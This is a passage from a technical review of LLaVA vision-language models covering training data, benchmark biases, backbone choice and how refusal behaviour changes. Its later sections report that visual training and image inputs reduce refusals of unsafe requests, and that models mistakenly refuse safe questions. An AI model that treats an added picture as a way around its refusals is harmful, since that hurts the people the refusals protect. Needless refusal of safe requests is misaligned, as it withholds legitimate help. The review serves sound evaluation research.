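P(yes | image) ÷ P(no | image) = [P(yes) ÷ P(no)] × [P(image | yes) ÷ P(image | no)]

The first factor on the right is the ratio of "yes" to "no" answers in training, and the second is the evidence from the image. If 90% of the training answers were "yes", the first factor would be 9, and a well-trained model would answer "no" only if the evidence from the image favoured "no" by more than nine to one. Weak evidence, such as a small or blurred object, would rarely be enough.

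On POPE, half of the correct answers are "yes", so a model that always answers "yes" has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 66.7. On the hardest version of the test, which asks about objects likely to appear in the scene, the original 7-billion-parameter LLaVA scored 70.1 and LLaVA-1.5 scored 84.2.

A model with this habit is useless for moderation even if its encoder detects harm well. It flags nearly every picture when asked "Is this picture unsafe?" and almost none when asked "Is this picture safe?", so its balanced accuracy is near 50% either way. A fair test should therefore use both wordings, or compare the probabilities of the two answers.

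### Short answers and format prompts

The first LLaVA also had trouble with short answers. GPT-4 had written LLaVA's training answers as full sentences, such as one stating that the image features a black SUV. Many academic tests accept only a word or phrase, so a correct sentence could count as wrong.

InstructBLIP had the opposite problem and could answer too briefly. Its training data included both conversations and academic questions with one-word answers. When Liu and colleagues asked it whether a picture was unusual and requested a detailed explanation, it replied only "yes". They blamed the training prompts, which did not make clear which kind of answer was wanted. They also blamed the developers' choice to train only the part that condenses the image, because the language model itself then could not learn when to be brief.

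In LLaVA-1.5's training data, each question that needed a short reply included the added sentence "Answer the question using a single word or phrase." Since visual instruction tuning also updates the language model, the model could learn to give short answers after this sentence and keep giving long ones elsewhere. Multiple-choice questions had a similar instruction to answer with a letter.

The researchers then made further changes one at a time. MME's perception score has a maximum of 2,000, and its questions all require a "yes" or "no":

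| Version (7 billion parameters) | MME | Change in MME | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA | 809.6 | | 25.5 |
| Add VQAv2, everyday questions with short answers | 1,197.0 | +387.4 | 27.7 |
| Add the format prompt | 1,323.8 | +126.8 | 26.3 |
| Replace the linear connector with an MLP | 1,355.2 | +31.4 | 27.8 |
| Add outside-knowledge and text-reading questions | 1,377.6 | +22.4 | 29.6 |
| Add questions about regions of an image | 1,426.5 | +48.9 | 30.8 |
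| Raise the resolution to 336 pixels | 1,450.0 | +23.5 | 30.3 |
| Add GQA | 1,469.2 | +19.2 | 30.7 |
| Add text-only ShareGPT conversations | 1,510.7 | +41.5 | 31.1 |

The first two changes account for 514 of the 701 points gained, or 73%. The format prompt added no pictures or new answers, so its 127 points must come from better use of what the model could already extract from an image. The effect of VQAv2 is harder to interpret because it contains people's answers to questions about photographs, including many "no" answers, so it could both improve recognition and correct the bias towards "yes". The size of each gain also depends on the order of the changes, and the prompt might have added less if it had come last.

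The score on MM-Vet, which tests open-ended answers, rose far less, and it fell by 1.4 points when the researchers added the format prompt. So the large rise in the MME score overstates how much the model improved at understanding pictures.

The model could also follow format instructions it had not trained on. VizWiz includes questions that can't be answered from the photograph, and the correct reply to these is "Unanswerable". When Liu and colleagues told LLaVA-1.5 to give this reply if information was missing, its accuracy on these questions rose from 11.1% to 67.8%. A low score on a new labelling task may therefore mean only that the prompt didn't make the available labels clear.

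### The 665,000-example mixture

The final training set for LLaVA-1.5 combined ten sources:

| Type of data | Sources | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's conversations, descriptions and reasoning | LLaVA-Instruct-158K | 158,000 |
| Questions with short answers | VQAv2, GQA, OKVQA, OCR-VQA | 244,000 |
| Multiple-choice questions | A-OKVQA | 66,000 |
| Regions and their descriptions | Visual Genome, RefCOCO | 134,000 |
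| One-sentence captions | TextCaps | 22,000 |
| Text-only conversations | ShareGPT | 40,000 |

The figures add up to 664,000 because of rounding. Most VQA datasets have several questions per picture, which the researchers merged into a single conversation, so there are more questions than conversations. They also repeated each A-OKVQA question as many times as it had answer options to make up for the shortage of multiple-choice data. The ShareGPT conversations come from the same source as Vicuna's training data.

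Much of this mixture appears redundant. When trained on a random half of it, the model kept more than 98% of its performance across the benchmarks. Its scores on POPE and ScienceQA did not fall, and its MMBench score rose slightly. Performance on these three tests also stayed steady when Liu and colleagues reduced the training data from 50% to 30% of the mixture.

The smaller sets were random samples, so they still contained every type of task. The result shows that the model needs fewer examples of each type, but not that a type can be left out. Adding GQA's own training questions, for example, raised accuracy on GQA from 51.4% to 62.0%.

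### What the later mixtures added

The first LLaVA-NeXT models trained on about 760,000 examples. According to Li and colleagues, the examples consisted of the LLaVA-1.5 mixture, five sets of diagrams, charts and documents, and 15,131 requests from users of LLaVA's online demonstration. GPT-4V wrote new answers to the requests. A later version added 20,000 COCO captions, which brought the total to 790,000.

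LLaVA-OneVision has a much larger mixture. The extra stage of training on detailed descriptions, which comes before visual instruction tuning, uses 4 million examples and also includes text for reading practice. AI systems or other software generated 99.8% of this material. Visual instruction tuning then has two phases. The first uses 3.2 million examples, each with a single image or with text only:

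| Category | Share of the 3.2 million |
|---|---|
| General questions and descriptions | 36.1% |
| Documents, charts and screens | 20.6% |
| Mathematics and reasoning | 20.1% |
| Text only | 14.3% |
| Reading text in images | 8.9% |

The text-only part comes from Magpie Pro, which replaced the ShareGPT conversations used since LLaVA-1.5. The second phase uses 1.6 million examples, made up of 560,000 with several images, 350,000 videos and 800,000 examples selected from the first phase.

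Li and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter model after each phase and found that new data helped most where the task required something the earlier data had not taught. On a task that asks for the differences between two pictures, the score rose from 7.9 to 39.2. On NExT-QA, a set of questions about videos, it rose from 61.6 to 79.4. The second phase's training data included both tasks. On ActivityNet-QA, the score rose only from 55.1 to 56.6, although the second phase included data from that source too. The researchers point out that a single frame is enough to answer many ActivityNet questions, so the model could handle them after training on images alone.

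Many of the datasets still needed a format prompt. Li and colleagues inspected the sources by hand. Early in the project, they also tested new ones by adding about 100,000 examples to the 790,000-example mixture and training a small model. If the model's scores fell, they checked the data again and adjusted the prompt. They used MME to check whether a model followed the required format.

*LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* describes an instruction set of 22 million examples, nearly seven times as many as in OneVision's first phase. The set has categories for captions, charts and tables, code and mathematics, counting and locating objects, reading text, science, general questions and specialised fields.

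### Labelled harmful content in the training data

At least one of these mixtures contains labelled harmful content. Li and colleagues list 8,500 examples from Hateful Memes among the general questions in OneVision's first phase. The dataset's full training set is the same size, and every meme in it is labelled hateful or non-hateful (*Detecting and Mitigating Hateful Content in Multimodal Memes with Vision-Language Models*, 2025). The format prompt asks for a single word or phrase, so the model presumably learned to answer with the label or an equivalent "yes" or "no".

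| Version | Visual instruction data | Labelled harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 158,000 | None |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 665,000 | None among its ten sources |
| LLaVA-NeXT, first models | 760,000, later 790,000 | None among its named sources |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 3.2 million, then 1.6 million | 8,500 labelled memes in the first phase |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 | 22 million | Not established |

The memes make up only about one in 380 of the first phase's examples, and the model trains on each of them once. Even so, it has been trained on the exact task, with the correct answers, using memes from the same collection as the test set. A OneVision score on Hateful Memes is therefore not zero-shot, and comparing it with a LLaVA-1.5 score does not isolate the effect of a better encoder or backbone.

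Hateful Memes is not on the list of data for OneVision's second phase. But the list includes 40,200 examples from the Cauldron, a collection of many public datasets, without specifying which of those datasets they come from. The first phase includes 186,070 examples from Vision-FLAN, another large collection of tasks. Either set of examples could contain further material labelled for harm.

The published categories for OneVision-1.5 do not show whether its data includes a set of hateful memes, because such a set could easily come under "general questions", as one did in OneVision. The data is public, with 21.9 million rows on the *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* download page, so anyone planning a zero-shot test could search it for those images and questions.

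The older versions are safer choices for such a test, although their data may still teach something about harm indirectly. ChatGPT's answers in the ShareGPT conversations, or GPT-4V's answers to the user requests in LLaVA-NeXT's data, could include refusals and warnings. Harmful pictures are probably rare among those requests. For the original LLaVA's demonstration, Liu and colleagues ran filters that blocked harmful text and images before they reached the model, and these filters may have stayed in place.

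## Whether a chat-tuned language model is a better starting point

Liu and colleagues chose Vicuna as the backbone for the first LLaVA because it followed text instructions well. But visual instruction tuning also teaches a model to follow instructions, and LLaVA-1.5's mixture has more than four times as many examples as its backbone, Vicuna v1.5, had conversations in its training data. A base model might therefore catch up during visual training. Chat tuning could even hurt if it gives the backbone habits that don't suit pictures, such as writing long answers from general knowledge.

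### What the backbone can do after the alignment stage

The alignment stage leaves the language model's weights unchanged, so testing the model right after this stage shows what the language model could already do. When Liu and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 at that point, it gave the one-word answer "Yellow." This must reflect Vicuna's own ability to follow a request, because the connector processes only the image, not the question.

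However, this ability may not come from Vicuna's chat tuning, because LLaMA's original training text probably also contained requests for short answers, followed by short answers. *MLAN* (Tu, Ni and colleagues, 2024) provides a partial comparison. It tested two base models, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, after LLaVA-1.5's alignment stage but before any instruction tuning. On the yes-or-no questions of POPE and MME, both models scored exactly what a model gets by always answering "yes" (on MME, 700 of 2,800 points). On the multiple-choice questions of MMBench, they scored 51.1 and 62.8, well above chance, so they could answer some kinds of question.

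These results suggest that a base model needs further training before it can give useful yes-or-no answers about pictures. But Tu and colleagues did not test chat-tuned versions of the same models at this stage. For LLaVA, it matters more whether base and chat-tuned models still differ after visual instruction tuning.

### Four chat-tuned backbones

For LLaVA-1.5, Liu and colleagues tried four backbones:

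| Backbone | Base model | Chat tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna v1.1 | LLaMA | About 75,000 ShareGPT conversations |
| Vicuna v1.3 | LLaMA | About 150,000 ShareGPT conversations |
| Vicuna v1.5 | Llama-2 | The same 150,000 conversations |
| Llama-2-Chat | Llama-2 | Meta's own tuning, including reinforcement learning from human feedback |

Vicuna v1.5 gave the best overall results, and the two backbones built on Llama-2 generally did better than the two built on LLaMA. Vicuna v1.3 and v1.5 were tuned on the same chat data, so the difference between them comes mainly from the base model. The difference was especially large on MMBench-CN, a Chinese translation of MMBench.

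Vicuna v1.5 and Llama-2-Chat have the same base model but were tuned differently. LLaVA models built on the two scored almost equally on MMBench, but the one built on Llama-2-Chat did worse on the Chinese version. Liu and colleagues attributed this partly to Llama-2-Chat's tuning data, which was mostly English, whereas Vicuna's ShareGPT data came from users writing in many languages. The content of text-only chat data can therefore affect how the finished model handles pictures.

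The experiment supports choosing Vicuna v1.5 over the other three backbones. It doesn't test whether chat tuning helps, because none of the four was a base model.

### Llama-2 against Vicuna

Karamcheti and colleagues ran that comparison. They built models on Llama-2 and on Vicuna v1.5 at two sizes, with the same CLIP encoder, the same 665,000 training examples and a single training stage. Across twelve benchmarks, they found no significant difference (p = 0.35, where they required p < 0.01). The scores on eight of the benchmarks show how close the models were:

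| Benchmark | Vicuna 7B | Llama-2 7B | Vicuna 13B | Llama-2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA (objects and relations) | 62.6 | 62.4 | 63.2 | 63.1 |
| VizWiz (photographs by visually impaired people) | 54.3 | 56.0 | 56.4 | 57.6 |
| TextVQA (writing in photographs) | 44.5 | 44.9 | 48.0 | 47.6 |
| RefCOCO (locating objects) | 64.1 | 65.2 | 69.0 | 68.5 |
| TallyQA (counting) | 61.6 | 59.2 | 63.3 | 62.5 |
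| AI2D (science diagrams) | 54.9 | 55.3 | 57.3 | 56.5 |
| POPE (absent objects) | 86.6 | 86.7 | 87.0 | 86.9 |
| VSR (true or false statements about position) | 51.5 | 63.7 | 70.1 | 65.7 |

Only VSR shows a large gap, with Llama-2 ahead at 7 billion parameters and Vicuna ahead at 13 billion. The smaller Vicuna model's score is what a model would get by always choosing the more common answer. Many of the paper's other 7-billion-parameter Vicuna models have the same score to two decimal places despite different encoders or image processing, so they very probably gave the same answer to every question, which the Llama-2 model did not do. But one benchmark with opposite results at two sizes doesn't show that chat tuning causes the problem.

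One objection to this experiment is that the Llama-2 models also received some chat tuning, because the training mixture included ShareGPT conversations, the same kind of data that had turned Llama-2 into Vicuna. Karamcheti and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter models without these conversations. The Llama-2 version then scored 62.9 on GQA and 45.5 on TextVQA, against 62.9 and 44.6 for Vicuna. On VizWiz, both models' scores fell by about ten points or more, to 43.6 and 44.8. The base model did not need the ShareGPT conversations to keep up with Vicuna on most tests. But it still learned from several hundred thousand visual questions and answers, which may be enough to teach it how to respond.

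Results were similar for a second pair of backbones. The base model Mistral 7B scored 63.3 on GQA and 61.7 on TallyQA, while its chat-tuned version scored 62.7 and 64.5.

### Longer and less accurate answers

The scores were similar, but Karamcheti and colleagues reported that the Vicuna models' answers were longer and less specific and contained more invented details. In one example, the Vicuna model's answer wrongly described a man in the picture as holding a knife. A moderation system that relied on such a description could flag a harmless photograph.

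They also asked both models about the history of a place in a photograph. The Llama-2 model identified the Great Wall of China and gave its approximate age and length. The Vicuna model described an ancient wall, possibly part of a fortress or a palace, and guessed that it had been important to the region. The Llama-2 answer was more specific but also slightly longer.

This evidence is weaker than the benchmark scores because it consists of selected examples and the POPE scores are practically the same. However, POPE could miss errors that appear only in longer descriptions.

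The researchers also used different prompts. They gave Vicuna its usual system message, which calls for "helpful, detailed, and polite answers", and gave the Llama-2 models no system message. The request for detail could explain some of the extra length, and longer answers have more room for mistakes. Separating the effect of the prompt from that of the backbone would require training and testing the models with the same message.

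### A small gain from a newer chat-tuned model

Tu and colleagues obtained a different result with Llama-3.2-3B. Their main experiments used the base model, and one further test used Meta's chat-tuned version instead. With the chat-tuned version, the average score rose from 59.13 to 60.98 on five visual benchmarks and from 64.50 to 67.74 on their text benchmarks. They suggested that the chat-tuned model needed less adaptation because it had already been trained on text in an instruction format.

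The visual gain of 1.85 points is modest. Changing the mixture of text and image examples raised the base model's average by almost as much, from 57.53 with the proportions used for LLaVA-1.5 to 59.13 with the paper's own. The paper also reports the chat-tuned version's results only as averages from one model size, so it isn't clear which tasks improved or whether the gain would recur in a second training run.

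Their training set was also unusual, since 75% of its 186,000 examples contained only text, leaving about 46,500 with images. Karamcheti and colleagues used more than ten times as many image examples. With so few, a backbone already trained to answer questions should have an advantage, while a larger set would give a base model more opportunity to learn.

### A formula for 34 backbones

In *What Transfers from Text to Vision?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the largest comparison so far. They trained more than 150 vision-language models built from 34 language-model backbones, which come from seven families and have 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. The backbones form 17 pairs, each with a base model and its chat-tuned version. Every vision-language model used the architecture of LLaVA-OneVision, which a different group developed. Li, Wang and colleagues trained the connector first, on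 about 5 million examples, and then the full model on about 12 million.

Li and colleagues wanted to predict a model's visual scores from its backbone's text scores. They tested each backbone on a large set of text benchmarks, which they reduced to 40 after merging and filtering. Principal component analysis, a method for condensing many related measurements into a few, turned these scores into three numbers. A weighted sum of the three gives a single text score, S. The researchers chose the weights that best predicted visual performance, using this formula:

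P = A·S + (B₀ − Bₘ·S)·ln D + P₀

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P | Average accuracy on 35 visual benchmarks, as a fraction |
| S | The backbone's text score before visual training, with 0 close to the average backbone |
| D | Amount of visual training data, in billions of tokens |
| A | How strongly text ability raises visual accuracy |
| B₀ | How fast accuracy rises with data when S is 0 |
| Bₘ | How much this rate falls as S increases |
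| P₀ | A constant for baseline performance, such as the score from guessing |

Because of the logarithm, each doubling of the data adds the same amount for a given backbone. For a base model with S = 0, it adds 0.0160 × ln 2 ≈ 0.011, or 1.1 percentage points. A stronger backbone starts higher but gains less from the same pictures. With S = 0.3, near the top of the range for backbones of up to 8 billion parameters, doubling the data adds about 0.9 points.

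Li and colleagues then fitted the formula separately to the base and chat-tuned backbones:

| Backbones | A | B₀ | Bₘ | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.212 | 0.0160 | 0.0078 | 1.33 points |
| Chat-tuned | 0.254 | 0.0149 | 0.0104 | 1.11 points |

According to these figures, text ability raises visual accuracy more in chat-tuned models than in base models, but base models gain more from additional visual data. The researchers concluded that base models are the better starting point when there is enough data.

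### How large the predicted difference is

Subtracting the base formula from the chat-tuned one gives the chat-tuned model's lead at a given S:

Lead = 0.042·S − (0.0011 + 0.0026·S)·ln D + c

Here c is the difference between the two values of P₀. Li and colleagues did not publish those values, so the formula can't show which type of model is ahead. But c cancels out when one compares two amounts of data, D₁ and D₂:

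Change in lead = −(0.0011 + 0.0026·S)·ln(D₂ ÷ D₁)

The token counts they mention for their own runs range from about 12.5 billion to 50 billion. The table gives the predicted change over that range and over a much longer one:

| S | From 12.5 to 50 billion tokens | From 12.5 to 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.15 points | −0.41 points |
| 0.3 | −0.26 points | −0.69 points |
| 0.6 | −0.37 points | −0.98 points |

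Even with forty times as much data, the base model gains less than one point on its chat-tuned counterpart. The formula's average error is larger than any of these changes. A fitted trend can be more accurate than the individual predictions because it combines many results, but the researchers give no margins of error for the constants.

The evidence for Bₘ is particularly weak among smaller models. When Li and colleagues removed this term, the average error for backbones of up to 8 billion parameters rose only from 1.259 to 1.266 points. The term made more difference for the 72-billion-parameter base model, where removing it raised the error from 2.055 to 2.374.

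They also say that base models have a greater advantage when the backbone is more capable. This is true of the rate of improvement, but the formula implies the opposite for the scores themselves. At 50 billion tokens, increasing S from 0 to 0.3 moves the comparison about one point in the chat-tuned model's favour, because its A is larger. This effect would reverse only at around ten quadrillion tokens. Comparing the two at equal S is somewhat artificial, though, because chat tuning changes a backbone's text scores and the two groups were fitted separately.

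### Results from matched pairs

Comparing a base model directly with its own chat-tuned version avoids this problem. For each pair, Li and colleagues fitted two lines of the form

accuracy = α + β·ln D

and calculated where they cross. If the base model has the steeper line, it overtakes the chat-tuned model at D*, where

ln D* = (α_chat − α_base) ÷ (β_base − β_chat)

The published slopes and crossing points are enough to work out the chat-tuned model's lead at any amount of data. It equals (β_base − β_chat) · ln(D* ÷ D). For Llama-3.2-1B, the difference in slope is 0.828 and D* is 85.2 billion tokens, so the lead at 12.5 billion is 0.828 × ln(85.2 ÷ 12.5) ≈ 1.6 points. The other leads below come from the same calculation:

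| Pair | Difference in slope | Chat-tuned lead at 12.5 billion tokens | Chat-tuned lead at 50 billion tokens | Base model overtakes at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.828 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 85 billion |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.903 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 235 billion |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.117 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 588 billion |
| Falcon3-3B | 0.024 | 0.7 | 0.7 | No realistic amount |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.084 | Base ahead | Base ahead | Already ahead |
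| Falcon3-10B | −0.098 | Not published | Not published | Chat-tuned version improves faster |

The individual pairs fit the overall formula only loosely. Between 12.5 and 50 billion tokens, the chat-tuned model's lead shrinks by 1.2 to 1.5 points in the first three pairs, several times as much as the formula predicts, but barely changes in the other three. An average across all the backbones hides these differences.

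The chat-tuned version is ahead at 50 billion tokens in four of the six pairs. Among all pairs in which the base model improves faster, the trend lines cross at a median of 141 billion tokens, nearly three times as much data. The claim that base models make better backbones therefore depends largely on extending the lines beyond the data, and they may bend before they cross. Training on that much data is realistic for a large developer. Li and colleagues note that the makers of Qwen2.5-VL trained it on 4.1 trillion tokens.

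### The "alignment tax" hypothesis

Li and colleagues attribute the slower improvement of chat-tuned models to an "alignment tax". They suggest that tuning a model heavily on the format of text instructions makes its internal representations less flexible, so it adapts less easily to visual tokens. They did not measure this flexibility, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

A simpler possible explanation is that a chat-tuned model has less left to learn. Visual instruction data teaches a model both how to use an image and how to answer a request, and a chat-tuned model has already learned much of the second. Its scores could therefore rise more slowly even if chat tuning did no damage. This would explain why base models catch up, but not why they would overtake chat-tuned ones, a result that still needs testing. If a base model did finish clearly ahead after several hundred billion tokens,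 the alignment tax would become more plausible.

### Why the studies disagree

The amount of data explains some of the disagreement. Tu and colleagues trained on about 60 million tokens in the instruction stage and found an advantage for the chat-tuned model. Li and colleagues used hundreds of times more, and in several pairs the advantage shrank as the data increased.

The result for Llama-2 and Vicuna doesn't fit this pattern. LLaVA-1.5's mixture has around 625,000 examples with images, which produce 360 million visual tokens. With the text added, the total is probably still below a billion. If the line for Llama-3.2-1B held at half a billion tokens, the chat-tuned model would lead by more than four points, but Karamcheti and colleagues found no significant lead. Extending the line that far may be unjustified, and the choice of backbone probably matters too.

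Newer chat-tuned models often go through more extensive training than Vicuna did, and Li and colleagues describe them as superior to their base versions on text benchmarks. The term "chat-tuned" therefore covers backbones that have gained very different amounts from the tuning. Doubling the visual data adds about 1.5 points for an average Gemma backbone and 0.8 for an average Falcon3 backbone, while the gain differs by only about 0.1 points between base and chat-tuned models.

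The method of tuning can matter even when the backbone stays the same. *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025) compares two versions each of Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. One version was trained on ordinary instructions and answers. The other was trained on examples that placed a relevant passage before the answer, with the loss calculated only on the answer, which encouraged the model to use the passage instead of its memory. Both versions then went through identical LLaVA training.

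The models trained to use passages invented less about pictures. With Llama 2, the share of mentioned objects that were not in the image fell from 9.3% to 7.3%. The POPE score rose only from 84.7 to 85.5, which again suggests that yes-or-no questions capture little of the problem. Neither version was given images during text tuning, so the tendency to rely on supplied information seems to have carried over from passages to pictures. Vicuna's tendency to invent details, if it is real, may therefore come from the conversations it was trained on and not from chat tuning in general. The visual part of this experiment didn't include an untuned backbone, so it can't show whether either kind of tuning is better than none.

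The comparison also depends on the benchmark. When Li and colleagues fitted their formula to separate groups of tests, doubling the data added 1.8 points on documents for an average backbone, but only 0.5 points on tests of invented details and instruction following. A base model would therefore have more chance to catch up through visual training in a study made up mostly of document tests. On the second group, the backbone's initial abilities are likely to matter for longer. That group is closer to what moderation requires, because a moderation system must follow a policy and avoid claiming to see things that aren't there.

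For a model trained on as much data as LLaVA-1.5, chat tuning probably adds between zero and a few points on general benchmarks. Vicuna was a reasonable choice, but Llama-2 would probably have produced a model with similar scores.

### What this implies for judging harm

None of these studies tested whether a chat-tuned backbone helps a model classify harmful images. Li and colleagues' 35 visual benchmarks cover general questions, science, documents, invented details and instruction following. The visual tests in *MLAN* and *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* are also general. Karamcheti and colleagues tried offensive prompts on some of their models to see what the models would write, but did not test whether the models could recognise offensive material.

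The closest measurement comes from one of the text benchmarks behind S, which tests whether a backbone can detect dark humour, a skill that might help with cruel memes. Higher scores on it were associated with slightly lower visual performance, and the direction was the same in five of six repeated fits. This is weak evidence about memes, because the visual tests contained no task of that kind and the association was small.

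Models with similar general scores could still differ in how well they judge harm. Vicuna may have learned from ChatGPT's answers what people consider offensive, knowledge that the visual benchmarks didn't test. Chat tuning might also make a model more cautious, which would raise its recall but cause more false alarms.

A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Karamcheti and colleagues released all their trained models, including the matched Llama-2 and Vicuna versions, and LLaVA-1.5's ten data sources contain no labelled harmful content. Researchers could give both versions the same unsafe and safe images, ask the question in both wordings, and compare the two models' AUROC and balanced accuracy.

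## How much of the chat tuning survives visual training

LLaVA models built on base and chat-tuned backbones reach similar benchmark scores. One possible reason is that visual instruction tuning, which updates all of the backbone's weights, overwrites part of the chat tuning. Researchers have tested two abilities from chat tuning: following instructions about the form of an answer, and declining harmful requests. A moderation system needs a model that follows format instructions so that it returns a usable label, but a model's refusals can interfere with labelling.

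### Following instructions about the answer's form

Shiono, Miyawaki and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models*, put two chat-tuned backbones, Llama 2-Chat 7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, into the LLaVA-1.5 design. They had GPT-4V caption 5,000 COCO photographs, and GPT-4 then wrote a question and two answers for each. One answer obeyed a format instruction, such as using only lower-case letters, and the other ignored it. From these they made four training sets:

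| Training set | Input | Format instructions |
|---|---|---|
| FOVIT | Photograph | Yes |
| NoFOVIT | Photograph | No |
| FOIT | Caption only | Yes |
| NoFOIT | Caption only | No |

They also trained a version on the GPT-4-written examples from the first LLaVA, which contain no explicit format instructions.

The test used about 89,000 text-only items from nine classification datasets, such as film reviews to sort into positive and negative. The instructions either gave the labels their natural meaning, replaced them with arbitrary words such as "foo" and "bar", or swapped them, so that the correct label for a positive review was "negative". A model that ignores the instructions can do well only with the natural labels.

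The researchers calculated F1 from the words of each answer. If the correct answer is "positive" and the model writes "The movie review is positive", the software drops "the" and compares the remaining four words with the label. Recall is 100%, precision is 25% and F1 is 40%.

Almost every kind of fine-tuning, including training on the first LLaVA's data, lowered F1 below the original backbone's score. The only exception was Llama 2-Chat trained on captions with format instructions. Models trained with format instructions did better than those trained without them, whether or not the training included pictures. Text-only training without format instructions also lowered the score, so pictures aren't needed to cause the loss.

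Shiono and colleagues then added the 5,000 FOVIT examples to the first LLaVA's data, where they made up about 3% of the total. F1 rose with both backbones. The researchers plotted F1 in charts and gave exact figures for recall and for LLaVA-Bench, the test of open-ended answers about varied images:

| Backbone | Training data | Recall | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat | First LLaVA's data | 49.9% | 50.4 |
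| Llama 2-Chat | With FOVIT added | 59.8% | 49.4 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | First LLaVA's data | 66.9% | 45.4 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | With FOVIT added | 67.4% | 49.0 |

The researchers concluded that the models without FOVIT usually gave the right label but put it inside a sentence. This fits Llama 3.1, whose recall hardly changed when its F1 improved. It is less convincing for Llama 2-Chat, because a recall of 49.9% means that about half of the correct labels were missing from its answers. Wordiness can't explain the missing labels, so some answers must have contained the wrong label or none at all.

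The released LLaVA-1.5 probably lost less of its chat tuning than these models did, because its 665,000-example mixture includes many format prompts. But most of those prompts ask for a short phrase or a letter, while applying a label that a moderation policy defines in an unusual way is closer to the "foo" and "bar" test.

### General text abilities

Visual training does less damage to the backbone's knowledge. In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-Chat with the LLaVA-1.5 method. The model's average score over seven text benchmarks, covering knowledge, common sense, mathematics and other languages, was 51.4 before and after this training.

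However, an average can hide losses. Tu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter base model on a mixture with 6% text-only examples, as in LLaVA-1.5. Its average on eight text benchmarks barely changed, from 58.8 to 58.7, but its score on CosmosQA, a test of common-sense reading, fell from 67.8 to 47.6. A mixture with 75% text kept the CosmosQA score at 64.8, so the losses depend partly on how much text the visual training includes.

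### Refusals learned from text-only conversations

Some of the 40,000 ShareGPT conversations in LLaVA-1.5's mixture contain offensive requests and ChatGPT's guarded replies. According to Karamcheti and colleagues, these conversations are the mixture's only source of safety training. When they removed the ShareGPT conversations, overall benchmark performance rose slightly but not significantly (p = 0.137), although performance on VizWiz fell.

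The researchers also gave the models openly offensive prompts, mostly about race, nationality and gender. Models built on the base version of Llama-2 lacked even minimal safeguards when trained without the ShareGPT conversations, and one gave a clearly racist answer. Adding the conversations gave the models some safeguards. Text-only training data can therefore affect how a vision-language model responds to offensive questions, although the difference hardly shows in the benchmark scores.

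The researchers called this small qualitative probe "cursory" and reported no refusal rates. It shows what a base model can learn during visual training, but not how much of its earlier tuning a chat-tuned model keeps.

### Fewer refusals of both harmful and harmless questions

A more direct test gives the same text questions to a backbone and to the LLaVA model built on it. Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, did this with XSTest, which has 200 unsafe questions and 250 safe ones that look similar, such as how to shoot a photo. They counted a question as answered if the reply contained none of a list of refusal phrases. The last column treats each refusal as a label of "unsafe" and gives the balanced accuracy calculated from their figures:

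| Model | Unsafe questions answered | Safe questions answered | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 9.5% | 74.0% | 82% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 26.5% | 91.2% | 82% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, cleaned data | 22.5% | 83.1% | 80% |
| Vicuna 13B | 5.5% | 75.2% | 85% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 10.0% | 85.2% | 88% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B, cleaned data | 6.5% | 83.2% | 88% |

Visual training made the smaller model answer nearly three times as many unsafe questions, but it also removed most of its mistaken refusals of safe ones. Balanced accuracy did not fall at either size. The model seems to have become more willing to answer in general, but no worse at telling safe questions from unsafe ones.

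The loss of refusals could have the same cause as the habit of answering "yes". Nearly every example in visual instruction tuning pairs a request with an answer, so training makes refusals less likely whatever the request. Harmful training data explains only part of the loss. Zong and colleagues used an automatic classifier to find 247 unsafe examples in LLaVA's data, and removing them restored only some of the refusals.

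Lee and colleagues filtered unsafe text and images out of both training stages, but Llama-2-Chat's behaviour still changed a lot after visual training. Its share of harmful replies on SorryBench, a set of unsafe requests, rose from 6.5% to 26.2%, and its refusals of XSTest's safe questions fell from 68.0% to 19.6%. In their tests, Vicuna's refusals of the same safe questions fell only from 27.3% to 25.3%, whereas Zong and colleagues' figures imply a fall from 26.0% to 8.8%. The two groups detected refusals differently and may have used different prompts, so the size of this shift in Vicuna is uncertain.

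### Requests that come with a picture

Models refuse much less often when part of the request is an image. In *MMAligner*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on 972 requests, each in a text-only version and a version with the same meaning that combined text and a picture. LLaVA-1.5 and a LLaVA-NeXT model refused less than 5% of the unsafe requests that came with a picture. Across these and two other open models, the picture lowered the refusal rate by an average of 32 percentage points.

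The models had usually recognised what the user wanted, since GPT-5.4-mini judged that 83–98% of the replies that weren't refusals engaged at least partly with the unsafe intent. The researchers also used text requests to estimate the boundary between answering and refusing in a model's internal features. When they moved the features of requests with pictures to the refusing side, the models started refusing requests, even harmless ones. The backbone's refusal mechanism therefore still worked, but requests with pictures rarely triggered it.

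Newer models can refuse most harmful requests even after visual training. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested ten recent models in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), and these refused between 79% and nearly 100% of harmful requests in plain text. Five of them refused more than 90% whether the accompanying image was harmful, harmless or blank. These models differ from LLaVA in many ways, so the result doesn't show which part of their training accounts for their refusals.

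*A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that adding a blank image shifted the refusal threshold in 17 of 22 settings, making ten stricter and seven looser. Refusals of harmless requests rose by up to 34 percentage points, and refusals of harmful ones fell by up to 33. A refusal rate measured on text is therefore a poor predictor of how the same model will respond to an image.

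### Refusing a request and recognising harm

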